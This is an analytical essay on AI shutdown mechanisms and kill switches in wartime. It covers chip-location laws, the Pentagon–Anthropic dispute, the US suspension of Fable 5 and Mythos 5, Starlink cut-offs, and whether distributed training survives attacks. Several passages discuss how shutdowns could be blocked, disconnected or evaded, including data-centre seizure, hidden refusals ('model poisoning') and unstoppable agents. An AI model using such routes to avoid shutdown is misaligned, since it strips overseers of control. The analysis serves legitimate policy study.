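The best-known flaw in Clipper also counts against Nvidia's argument, because it let users escape government control but did not let foreign spies listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could fool the chip into encrypting calls that the government could not decrypt. The check meant to prevent this was only 16 bits long, so a random guess had one chance in 65,536 of passing, and a computer could keep guessing until one did. A similar flaw in an AI off-switch would let someone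 block a shutdown.

A compulsory off-switch would most resemble Clipper in creating a small set of keys that mattered to every chip and in giving owners no way to opt out. Nvidia's standard is the user's "knowledge and consent", and letting owners watch the mechanism work would provide only the knowledge. The harm from a stolen key would be less similar. A thief with Clipper's keys could have listened for years without anyone noticing, and nobody can take back a secret once an enemy has heard it. Owners would notice a false shutdown at once and could usually reverse it. A stolen shutdown key would therefore be less serious than a stolen Clipper key in peacetime, but during an air raid an hour without computers could be worse than years of eavesdropping.

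### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is about locating chips, although people often bring up the Clipper Chip and kill switches when they argue about it. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to choose a method, such as inspections, company certifications or signals from the chip, and require it for exported chips. Laiba Rehman calculates in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment.

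The signalling method times a message between the chip and a server in a known place. A signal in optical fibre covers about 125 miles in a thousandth of a second, so a quick answer proves the chip is near the server. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says this method would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and could be added with a software update.

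The Fund says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The Commerce Department therefore could not use the act to demand an off-switch, but a manufacturer could still build one and Congress could require one in another law. The Fund's answer to the Clipper comparison covers only location checks, which need no new circuits and can't read anyone's data, so it doesn't rebut Nvidia's objections to an off-switch such as Petrie's.

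The act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reports that in July senators prepared to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders later agreed to this. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last approval they needed came on 3 December from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but negotiators had not yet released the text, so it was unclear whether the clause about kill switches was still there.

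Nvidia has started tracking chips without waiting for the law to require it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates where chips are from signal delays and other server data, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). In 2025 Nvidia defended optional software of this kind, but these customers now have to use it. An enemy who broke into a tracking system that only collects data could find out where chips are and use that to choose targets, but could not switch the chips off. A later version that could also change settings would be more like the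 system that Viasat lost control of.

### Chinese suspicion of the H20

Even a suspected kill switch can cause trouble. In July 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to satisfy American export rules. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such features and published its case against kill switches five days later.

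Nobody has published evidence of a switch in the H20. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying it, and within weeks Nvidia had reportedly told some suppliers to stop work on it. Beijing also wanted to promote Chinese chips and had trade disputes with Washington, so it is hard to say how much of this came from fear of a switch. Beijing has kept objecting to American controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its reaction in July to the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill.

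In a war, a country that believes its enemy can switch off its chips may treat an ordinary software fault as the start of an attack. Nvidia can't prove that no switch exists, because no inspection could cover every circuit in every chip. If the shutdown mechanism were published, both sides would at least know what a shutdown order could do and what evidence it would leave.

### False shutdowns and blocked shutdowns

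An enemy can exploit a false shutdown more easily than a blocked one. For a false shutdown, the enemy has to get one order through at the right moment. Blocking a shutdown hurts the defender only if an AI system needs to be stopped, so the enemy also has to cause that emergency or wait for one. But a blocked shutdown could do much more harm, because an AI agent that nobody can stop may keep causing damage, while a false shutdown ends when engineers restart the machines.

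| System | After a false shutdown | After a blocked shutdown | Usually worse in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence during a raid | Missiles may get through within minutes | Faulty software may fire on friendly aircraft until crews take over | False shutdown |
| Hospital models | Staff work more slowly and some patients suffer | Bad advice continues until staff notice | False shutdown |
| Agents that can reach outside computers | Work stops until a restart | Damage may spread to other networks | Blocked shutdown |
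| Training of a possibly dangerous model | The project loses hours or days | Developers may lose control of the model | Blocked shutdown |

As with nuclear weapons, many safeguards against false orders make genuine orders more likely to fail, and vice versa. Suppose that requiring a second official's approval cuts the chance of a false shutdown during a war from 10% to 2% but raises the chance that a genuine order fails from 5% to 15%, and that there is a 20% chance of needing a genuine order. The second approval would prevent a false shutdown in 8% of wars and block a genuine one in 2% (20% of the 10-point increase). It is worth having unless a blocked shutdown would do more than four times as much harm as a false one. If a genuine order were certain to be needed, the approval would be worth having only if a blocked shutdown did less than 0.8 times as much harm as a false one. These numbers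 are invented, but they suggest that stopping a hospital's models should require more approvals than stopping an agent that can attack other computers.

An enemy could probably use a forged shutdown order only once, because the defender would then change the keys or close the channel. A sensible enemy would therefore save it for the first hours of a war, which is when the KA-SAT satellite network went down during Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Engineers who had just lost their air defences to a forged order might disconnect the shutdown channel to prevent a second one, which would block all later shutdowns until they felt safe reconnecting it.

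## Can control over shutdown be used for coercion?

Whoever can lawfully switch off an AI system can threaten to do so unless the people who rely on it meet a demand. An outside power can also threaten whoever controls the switch. Neither threat requires the stolen keys or forged orders that an enemy would use to hijack the switch.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised concerns about coercion by both sides. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic would use its control over a model to interfere with military operations. Anthropic, which was itself under threat from the Pentagon, said it had no such control.

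### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

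According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree on 24 February 2026. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

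Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and the armed forces reportedly kept using it in the war with Iran.

In March the government argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. The fear arose partly because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.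 The Pentagon did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation.

The government soon changed its argument. On 17 March Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

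### Where the model runs decides who can stop it

Anthropic argued that it hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon or a contractor then runs on its own systems. The model does not change after delivery, and the company cannot see the military's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The government offered the California court no evidence to the contrary.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it directly | What the supplier can withhold |
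|---|---|---|
| The supplier's servers | The supplier | All use of the model |
| Servers in the customer's country that the supplier can reach | The supplier | All use of the model |
| The customer's isolated servers | The customer or its contractor | New versions and support |
| Isolated servers whose chips need licences | The customer, or the licensing authority once licences expire | New versions and support |

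NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article for British businesses, warns that hosting a model in the UK does not stop a foreign supplier from connecting to the data centre and shutting the service down. To prevent this, the customer has to run the servers and block the supplier's access to them.

Isolation doesn't remove restrictions that the supplier has trained into the model. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem, and a model can refuse in the same way on a machine with no outside connection. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, which should catch obvious refusals but might miss one designed to appear only in rare circumstances. The government called this model poisoning, but the court found no articulable reason to suspect that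 Anthropic would do it.

A supplier can also withhold new versions of a model. That would hardly matter during a battle, since the old version would keep working. It would matter more in a long war against an enemy whose models kept improving.

### What the courts decided

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it. The law behind that designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by being stubborn over a contract.

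Hegseth had also used a second law, from 2018, whose use only the federal appeals court in Washington can review. In April that court asked the parties whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery (D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The 2018 law covers a risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, the company's good intentions didn't matter.

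The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and that the Pentagon will keep needing new versions because it can't rely on models "trapped in amber". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had a remote switch. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

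On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Washington designation remains in effect in the meantime.

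Thayer (2026), supporting the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, reasonably argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious when the model runs on the supplier's servers, but much less so when the army holds its own copy.

The court record contains much better evidence of threats by the government than by Anthropic. Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused even though it expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon had alternatives. *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing. OpenAI said its own safeguards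 would have the same practical effect as the limits Anthropic wanted.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's power over Anthropic was clearer in June. On the afternoon of the 12th, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

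The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had come out only on 9 June, according to the German broadcaster DW. Fable 5 had been open to the public, while Mythos 5 was mostly limited to vetted organisations. Anthropic's older models kept working. On 26 June the Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Access returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the withdrawal.

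The order rested on an unusual reading of export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its published advice since 2009 had said that remote access to cloud software was not one. An American customer with employees in Canada sued. The department could issue the order without any of the findings that Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* would require before a shutdown. A single letter to one company removed two models worldwide, regardless of how many data centres they ran in.

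Observers disagree about whether this counts as using a kill switch against other countries. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the episode as the moment when a long-discussed threat became real. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that it was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, because Washington made no demand of its allies and American users lost access too. But allies now know that Washington can cut off their access, and a future US government could attach a demand.

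The order did put pressure on Anthropic. The government lifted it after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons, but it had just seen how an order could affect a competitor.

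### What foreign governments and firms did next

Foreign politicians reacted strongly. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The harm to hospitals was probably small, since they had had only three days to start depending on it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool its compute with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

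There is less evidence of action. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but it announced that plan on 3 June, before the cut-off. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes firms still relying on American suppliers, though one of its examples, a partnership between the French defence company Thales and Google, dates from May. Companies' contracts also give them little protection. NEPIC quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let Anthropic suspend a service that becomes unlawful without compensating customers for their losses.

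### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, provides more evidence about wartime cut-offs. Ukraine's army has relied on it since 2022 to direct artillery, fly drones and keep units in contact.

In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a Ukrainian offensive in late September 2022. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order and said at least a hundred terminals lost service. Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with each other, surveillance drones stopped working and artillery crews had trouble aiming. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled as a result, although Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. Nobody has published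 measurements that separate the effect of the outage from that of Russian resistance.

A separate dispute concerns Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had turned off coverage near the peninsula to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there was already off and Musk had refused a request to turn it on. For an army in the middle of an operation, that refusal has much the same effect as turning coverage off.

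In early February 2026, a cut-off hurt Russian forces, which had been using smuggled Starlink terminals, some of them mounted on attack drones. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked all others in Ukraine. Some Ukrainian units reportedly lost service too, because they had not yet registered.

Agence France-Presse, using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, calculated that Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, its fastest gain since the summer of 2023. The area was less than 0.2% of the Ukrainian territory that Russia held. The institute thought the Ukrainians were probably taking advantage of the block, while Russian officials played down its effect. The block probably helped, but it is unclear how much, because Russia was also restricting Telegram, which its soldiers used to communicate, and because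 maps of the front line are imprecise where neither side fully holds the ground.

In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink if it did not agree to a deal on its minerals. Such a threat would have been coercion. Blocking the Russian terminals was not really coercion, because SpaceX was not asking Russia for anything. Musk denied the report, and in March he promised never to turn off Ukraine's terminals. He had also said that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he did, which would have reminded Kyiv how much it depended on him.

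### Chip-making machines in Taiwan

Suppliers may also be able to disable the machines that make AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's leading AI chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch government did not publicly confirm this, and nobody has demonstrated such a shutdown.

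ASML might be able to disable its machines without a remote command. They need frequent maintenance, specialised parts and software updates, so they would gradually stop working if ASML's engineers stayed away. That would be slower than a remote shutdown but harder for an invader to block.

A threat to disable ASML's machines at TSMC would be fairly believable after an invasion of Taiwan, because ASML would already have lost TSMC as a normal customer. It might still not deter an invasion, since China has political reasons for wanting Taiwan that are unrelated to chips. Carrying out the threat would cut off the main supply of new AI chips to everyone, including the United States, but chips already in data centres would keep working.

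### When a threat to cut service works

A user threatened with a cut-off will compare the harm from giving in with the harm from losing the service until it finds a replacement. Suppose an army suffers 10 units of harm for every week without its AI and needs 26 weeks to replace it, roughly the period the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. A cut-off would do 260 units of harm, so the army might accept a demand that does 200. If a second supplier could take over within two weeks, the cut-off would do at most 20 units of harm, and the army would refuse the demand.

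The threat must also be believable. Cutting off a user costs the supplier business, and once the user has refused the supplier's demand, carrying out the threat may gain the supplier nothing immediately. The user will believe the threat only if the supplier seems to value something else more than the lost business, such as frightening its other customers or obeying its own government. SpaceX had little to lose when it blocked terminals that Russia had smuggled in, but it would have much more to lose by cutting off Ukraine, because every other army that used Starlink would notice.

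Each use of this control therefore gives users a reason to leave. If keeping the second supplier ready costs the army 40 a year and reduces its possible loss from 260 to 20, it is worth paying for when the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds 40/240, or about 17%. Few of Anthropic's foreign customers would have put the chance that high before June 2026. Many may still think it is lower, which would explain why they have changed so little. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that using such control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

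War increases the supplier's leverage, because an hour without air defence can do more harm than weeks without AI in peacetime, and nobody can find a new supplier that quickly. If the data centre is on its territory, a government under attack can respond by sending soldiers to seize the building and disconnect the supplier. That could keep a model running under shutdown on command if the government acted before the stop order arrived and had people who could run the system.

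Seizing a data centre would not help for long if its chips needed licences from abroad. This kind of dead-man's switch also makes coercion easier to disguise. Whoever controls the licences can delay renewing them and blame a technical fault, whereas everyone can recognise an order to shut down the chips as hostile.

### Threats against whoever holds the switch

An outside power might find it easier to frighten whoever controls a shutdown switch than to break into their systems. Isaacson reports that Russia's ambassador in Washington had told Musk that a Ukrainian attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. Musk said he refused Ukraine's request because he did not want SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. He may have refused even without the warning, but the episode shows that a foreign government can directly threaten the person who controls a service.

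Governments that control a shutdown switch are also open to economic pressure. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from the company's factory in China, and carmakers around the world began running short of simple chips. In November, after China had begun allowing exports again, the Dutch suspended their order. China could put similar pressure on the Netherlands over ASML's machines, or threaten it with something worse than a trade dispute.

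Threats against individuals have worked in bank robberies. In December 2004, a gang in Northern Ireland knew it needed two Northern Bank officials to rob the bank's Belfast headquarters, so it took both men's families hostage and made the officials help steal £26.5 million. Requiring several people to approve a shutdown would make this kind of coercion harder only if the enemy could not find and reach enough of them.

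No enemy is publicly known to have threatened AI staff or their families to cause or prevent a shutdown. This is weak evidence that these people are safe, because companies and governments have good reason to keep such a threat secret. Some foreign employees presumably have relatives abroad whom the local government could arrest. It is also unknown whether the people who can stop a model have any protection at home.

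The shutdown design determines what an enemy gains by frightening these people. If shutdown requires a command, staff who stay at home would leave a dangerous system running, but with a dead-man's switch their absence could stop the country's AI. In either case, the enemy may only need them to do nothing, which their colleagues could easily mistake for caution or illness.

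## Does spreading AI computing across many sites remove the weakness?

Spreading AI computing across many sites removes the weakness only if the surviving sites can keep working without the lost ones and an enemy can't stop them all by hitting something they share. Companies already train their largest models at several sites at once, but mainly because no single site has enough electricity. Having more sites doesn't make a company safer if it needs all of them to operate.

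### How many links does a network need?

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, studied how American forces could keep communicating after a nuclear attack. His *On Distributed Communications* (1964) compared three layouts. In a centralized network every station connects to one hub, so destroying the hub cuts everyone off. A decentralized network has several connected hubs, and an enemy has to destroy only a few of them to disable it. In a distributed network, which has no hubs, each station connects to several neighbours and passes messages along any route that still works.

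Baran tested the mesh by simulating attacks on 324 stations in an 18-by-18 grid. A station counted as surviving only if it was intact and could still reach the largest group of connected intact stations. If an attack has a 40% chance of destroying each station, only about 60% will stay intact however good the connections are, and some of those may be cut off. A network with about one link per station, the fewest that can join them all, is easy to split. With three links per station, which gives each station about six connections because every link joins two stations, even very heavy attacks cut off almost none of the intact stations. More than three or four links per station added little.

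The mesh, however, held only until the attack reached a certain strength, and then fell apart quickly. Stations also had to be free to find new routes. When Baran limited each pair of stations to three fixed routes, far more pairs lost contact. A company whose only plan is to move its work from one named site to another has a similar problem.

In Baran's network, surviving stations could still do useful work by communicating with each other, but half of the chips in an AI training run may be unable to continue without the other half.

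### Networks with hubs

Most real networks have hubs. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. The links were spread fairly evenly in one kind, while a few hubs had a large share of them in the other.

The network with hubs withstood random failures better. When 5% of its nodes failed at random, routes between the rest stayed as short as before, because most of the failed nodes had only a few links. But removing the best-connected 5% doubled the average route length, and removing about 18% of the nodes, again starting with the best-connected, broke the network into fragments. The even network broke up at about 28%, whether the nodes failed at random or an attacker chose them.

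A map of the internet with 6,209 nodes did worse than either model, breaking apart after the loss of about 3% of its best-connected nodes. The map is more than 25 years old and shows only which networks were connected, so the 3% is a poor guide to today's internet. But cloud computing still has hubs, and Yandex was one. A good safety record in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of how a network would hold up in a war, because accidents mostly hit minor parts of a network and an enemy can look for the hubs.

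### Ukraine moved abroad and Russia stayed at home

In the first months of Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine's government moved its core systems to American cloud companies, and the country's largest bank reportedly did the same. Russian law, by contrast, requires companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, and sanctions have made foreign services hard to use there. The Digital Economic Security Lab, led by Vili Lehdonvirta, argues that these policies gave Yandex and a few other firms a captive market. Yandex's cloud serves more than 50,000 businesses. Since 2022, its use appears to have grown in Russia and shrunk in every other country the lab tracked.

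In *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner*, Feoktistov (2026) counts nearly 200 data centres in Russia, but five companies hold two-thirds of the commercial market. A market source quoted by Kommersant puts 80–90% of the commercial sites in European Russia, mostly in Moscow and St Petersburg, although the country is large enough to place them much farther apart.

The Russian government seems less exposed than private companies. The Digital Economic Security Lab found that about 5% of the public-sector domains it sampled depend directly on Yandex. But that figure covers only email and the delivery of web pages, and it would miss a ministry whose supplier rents servers from Yandex. The lab does not know where the state keeps its most important systems, or how far it relies on Chinese clouds.

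The lab concludes that Russia is probably more vulnerable to this kind of warfare than Ukraine. That seems right, but the two countries differ in more than where they keep their data:

- Russia hit mostly web hosts and internet providers, while Ukraine went for the country's biggest technology company.
- Ukrainian firms had been working under bombardment for more than four years, and Yandex had planned for the loss of only one site.
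- Ukraine had allies with spare computing capacity who were willing to take its data. Russia had few such friends, though Yandex did move some work to three other Russian clouds.

Moving data abroad also didn't protect everything. A government database in Virginia is of little use to a household in Kyiv whose internet provider has lost its core equipment. Ukraine now depends on American companies as well, and in 2025 American negotiators reportedly raised the possibility of cutting off its Starlink service. No similar threat to its cloud services is publicly known.

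### Copying, serving and training

Storing copies of a model is the easiest way to spread AI across sites. A trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Copies also saved the data of many Amazon and Yandex customers after the strikes. But a stored model can't run without chips, so copies alone would not keep the service running.

Serving a model from many sites costs more but is not technically difficult, because any site with a copy can answer any request. The company needs spare capacity to take over the work of any sites it loses, which is cheaper with more sites. To survive the loss of three sites, Yandex would have had to keep half its capacity idle, but a company with 23 equal sites would need to keep only 13% idle.

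Training one model across sites is the hardest, because the chips are all improving the same model and have to keep exchanging results.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its scores, is easier to divide between sites. The attempts take much of the computing and can run far from the chips that update the model. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which one data centre updated the model and another ran the attempts. By default, every chip at the second site waited 7.8 seconds for each new version of the model. When one pair of chips fetched the new version and passed it on locally, only that pair waited for the long-distance transfer, for 2.5 seconds. With this setup, losing some of the sites that run attempts would only slow training, but losing the site that updates the model would stop it.

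### How far apart can the sites be?

In ordinary training, every chip processes some data, and then all the chips combine their corrections to the model before any of them starts the next step. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) reports that distance delays this exchange by about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres, while chips normally exchange data in millionths of a second. If a burst of local traffic causes some of the long-distance data to get lost, the sender has to transmit it again, and thousands of chips may have to wait.

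Companies have accepted the delay because they need the electricity. Meta trained its Llama 4 models on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta now has to spread its training across regions, some more than 200 kilometres apart, because no single location can power the next generation of models. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart, to work as one system.

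Splitting training across distant sites can slow it only slightly. In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips, half of them near Chicago and half in Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. The run was over 96% as fast as training at a single site.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger example, a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each link between neighbouring sites would need about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Training would take at most 5% longer than at one site, and the network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. That cost estimate may be too low, since an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* said Microsoft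 alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, though those presumably cover far more than one network.

None of this makes training harder to stop. If every site must finish each step before any can begin the next, losing one site halts the whole run. Suppose each of 23 sites has an independent 1% chance of being out of action on a given day. The chance that at least one is out is 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. Engineers could restart the run on the remaining sites from the last saved copy, so losing a site would usually just delay training. Epoch AI lists the extra points of failure among the reasons companies still prefer one big campus when they can get enough power for one.

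### Training that survives the loss of a site

A different method lets each site train its own copy of the model for a while before sharing what it has learned. In Google DeepMind's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, each site sends its changes to a central synchroniser, which merges whatever has arrived and sends the result back. The synchroniser can continue with changes from only one site, and the sites never wait for each other.

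In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. With the chips in eight separate groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training, even when conventional training could continue without the failed chips. The resulting models were about equally good.

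The method also needs far less communication. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that training across eight data centres would need 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions on connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In other tests, training continued after entire groups of chips dropped out.

This is the best evidence that a large company could keep training through an attack, but it has limits. The simulated failures were random breakdowns after which the chips came back, whereas a missile would remove a whole site for months. The models were also small by current standards, since Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had about two trillion parameters. Memory is an obstacle as well as bandwidth. *FoMoE* (2026), a proposal for spreading very large models across sites, points out that when each site holds a full copy, the site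 with the least memory limits the model's size. It would avoid this by giving each site only part of the model.

Two smaller experiments used computers with different owners. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues trained a small model on supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 kilometres apart. Sites dropped out four times in a day-long run, and the system had to reassign only 1.2% of the data it had handed out. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7, clearly worse than the 28.2 of a model trained at a single site.

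Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained across 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics chips and ordinary internet connections. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the training never depended on any one machine staying.

| Experiment | Sites | Parameters | Compared with one site | When a site drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
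| Nvidia | 2 | 340 billion | Over 96% of the speed | The run would normally halt |
| Google | 4 regions | 12 billion | Similar quality in related tests | Training continues |
| Palanciyan and colleagues | 3 supercomputers | 0.6 billion | Noticeably worse model | Training continues |
| Avraham and colleagues | 330 contributors' machines | 8.6 billion | 63% of the efficiency | Training continues |

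The experiment that trained the largest model was the least able to survive an attack. Companies might soon make large training runs more resilient, but nobody has publicly shown a leading model continuing to train after losing a site.

### How separate sites fail together

Backups work best when they fail for different reasons. In *On Distributed Communications Networks*, Baran (1962) wrote that adding parts one by one can improve reliability exponentially, as long as the causes of disruption are roughly independent for each part.

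Suppose each of five sites has an independent 10% chance of failing during a war, and any one of them can keep a service running. The chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance that something stops all five at once, the chance of losing the service rises to about one in 100. Building another five sites would hardly change that, so the money would be better spent on reducing the shared risk.

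Data centres at different sites can still depend on the same electricity grid. In 2024, a single fault made about 60 data centres in Virginia drop off the grid, but it did little harm because they had backup power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the AI chips at its Atlanta site have no generators or battery backup of the usual kind because the local grid is reliable enough. Microsoft expects 99.99% availability, or less than an hour of outage a year. Leaving out the backup is a sensible saving in peacetime, but an enemy could stop the chips by hitting a substation.

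Cables are another weak point. If someone cut the dedicated fibre between Wisconsin and Atlanta, a run that needed both sites would stall even if both buildings were intact. *GeoPipe* (2025) notes that data centres training together usually have no dedicated lines and share limited city or national links with other traffic. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in October 2026 Iran's security chief named undersea cables and data centres as targets if the fighting resumed.

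Even when the chips are spread across many sites, the software that coordinates them can be a single point of failure. All three supercomputers in the experiment by Palanciyan and colleagues took their data assignments from one virtual machine. In the run by Avraham and colleagues, a single program admitted new machines. Google's method relies on its synchroniser, although that needs only ordinary processors and Google divides it into parts. These programs are much easier to duplicate than a data centre, but a backup doesn't help if it accepts the same faulty command. Amazon's outage of October 2025 began in software that was supposed to keep services available, and the attack on KA-SAT went through the system for managing customers' modems.

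Sites can also share a supplier. If they all use the same chips, one bad firmware update could stop them all at once, and replacements would have to come from the same factories in Taiwan. Using chips from several makers would help. Google and Palanciyan et al. both showed that different types of chip can work on the same model.

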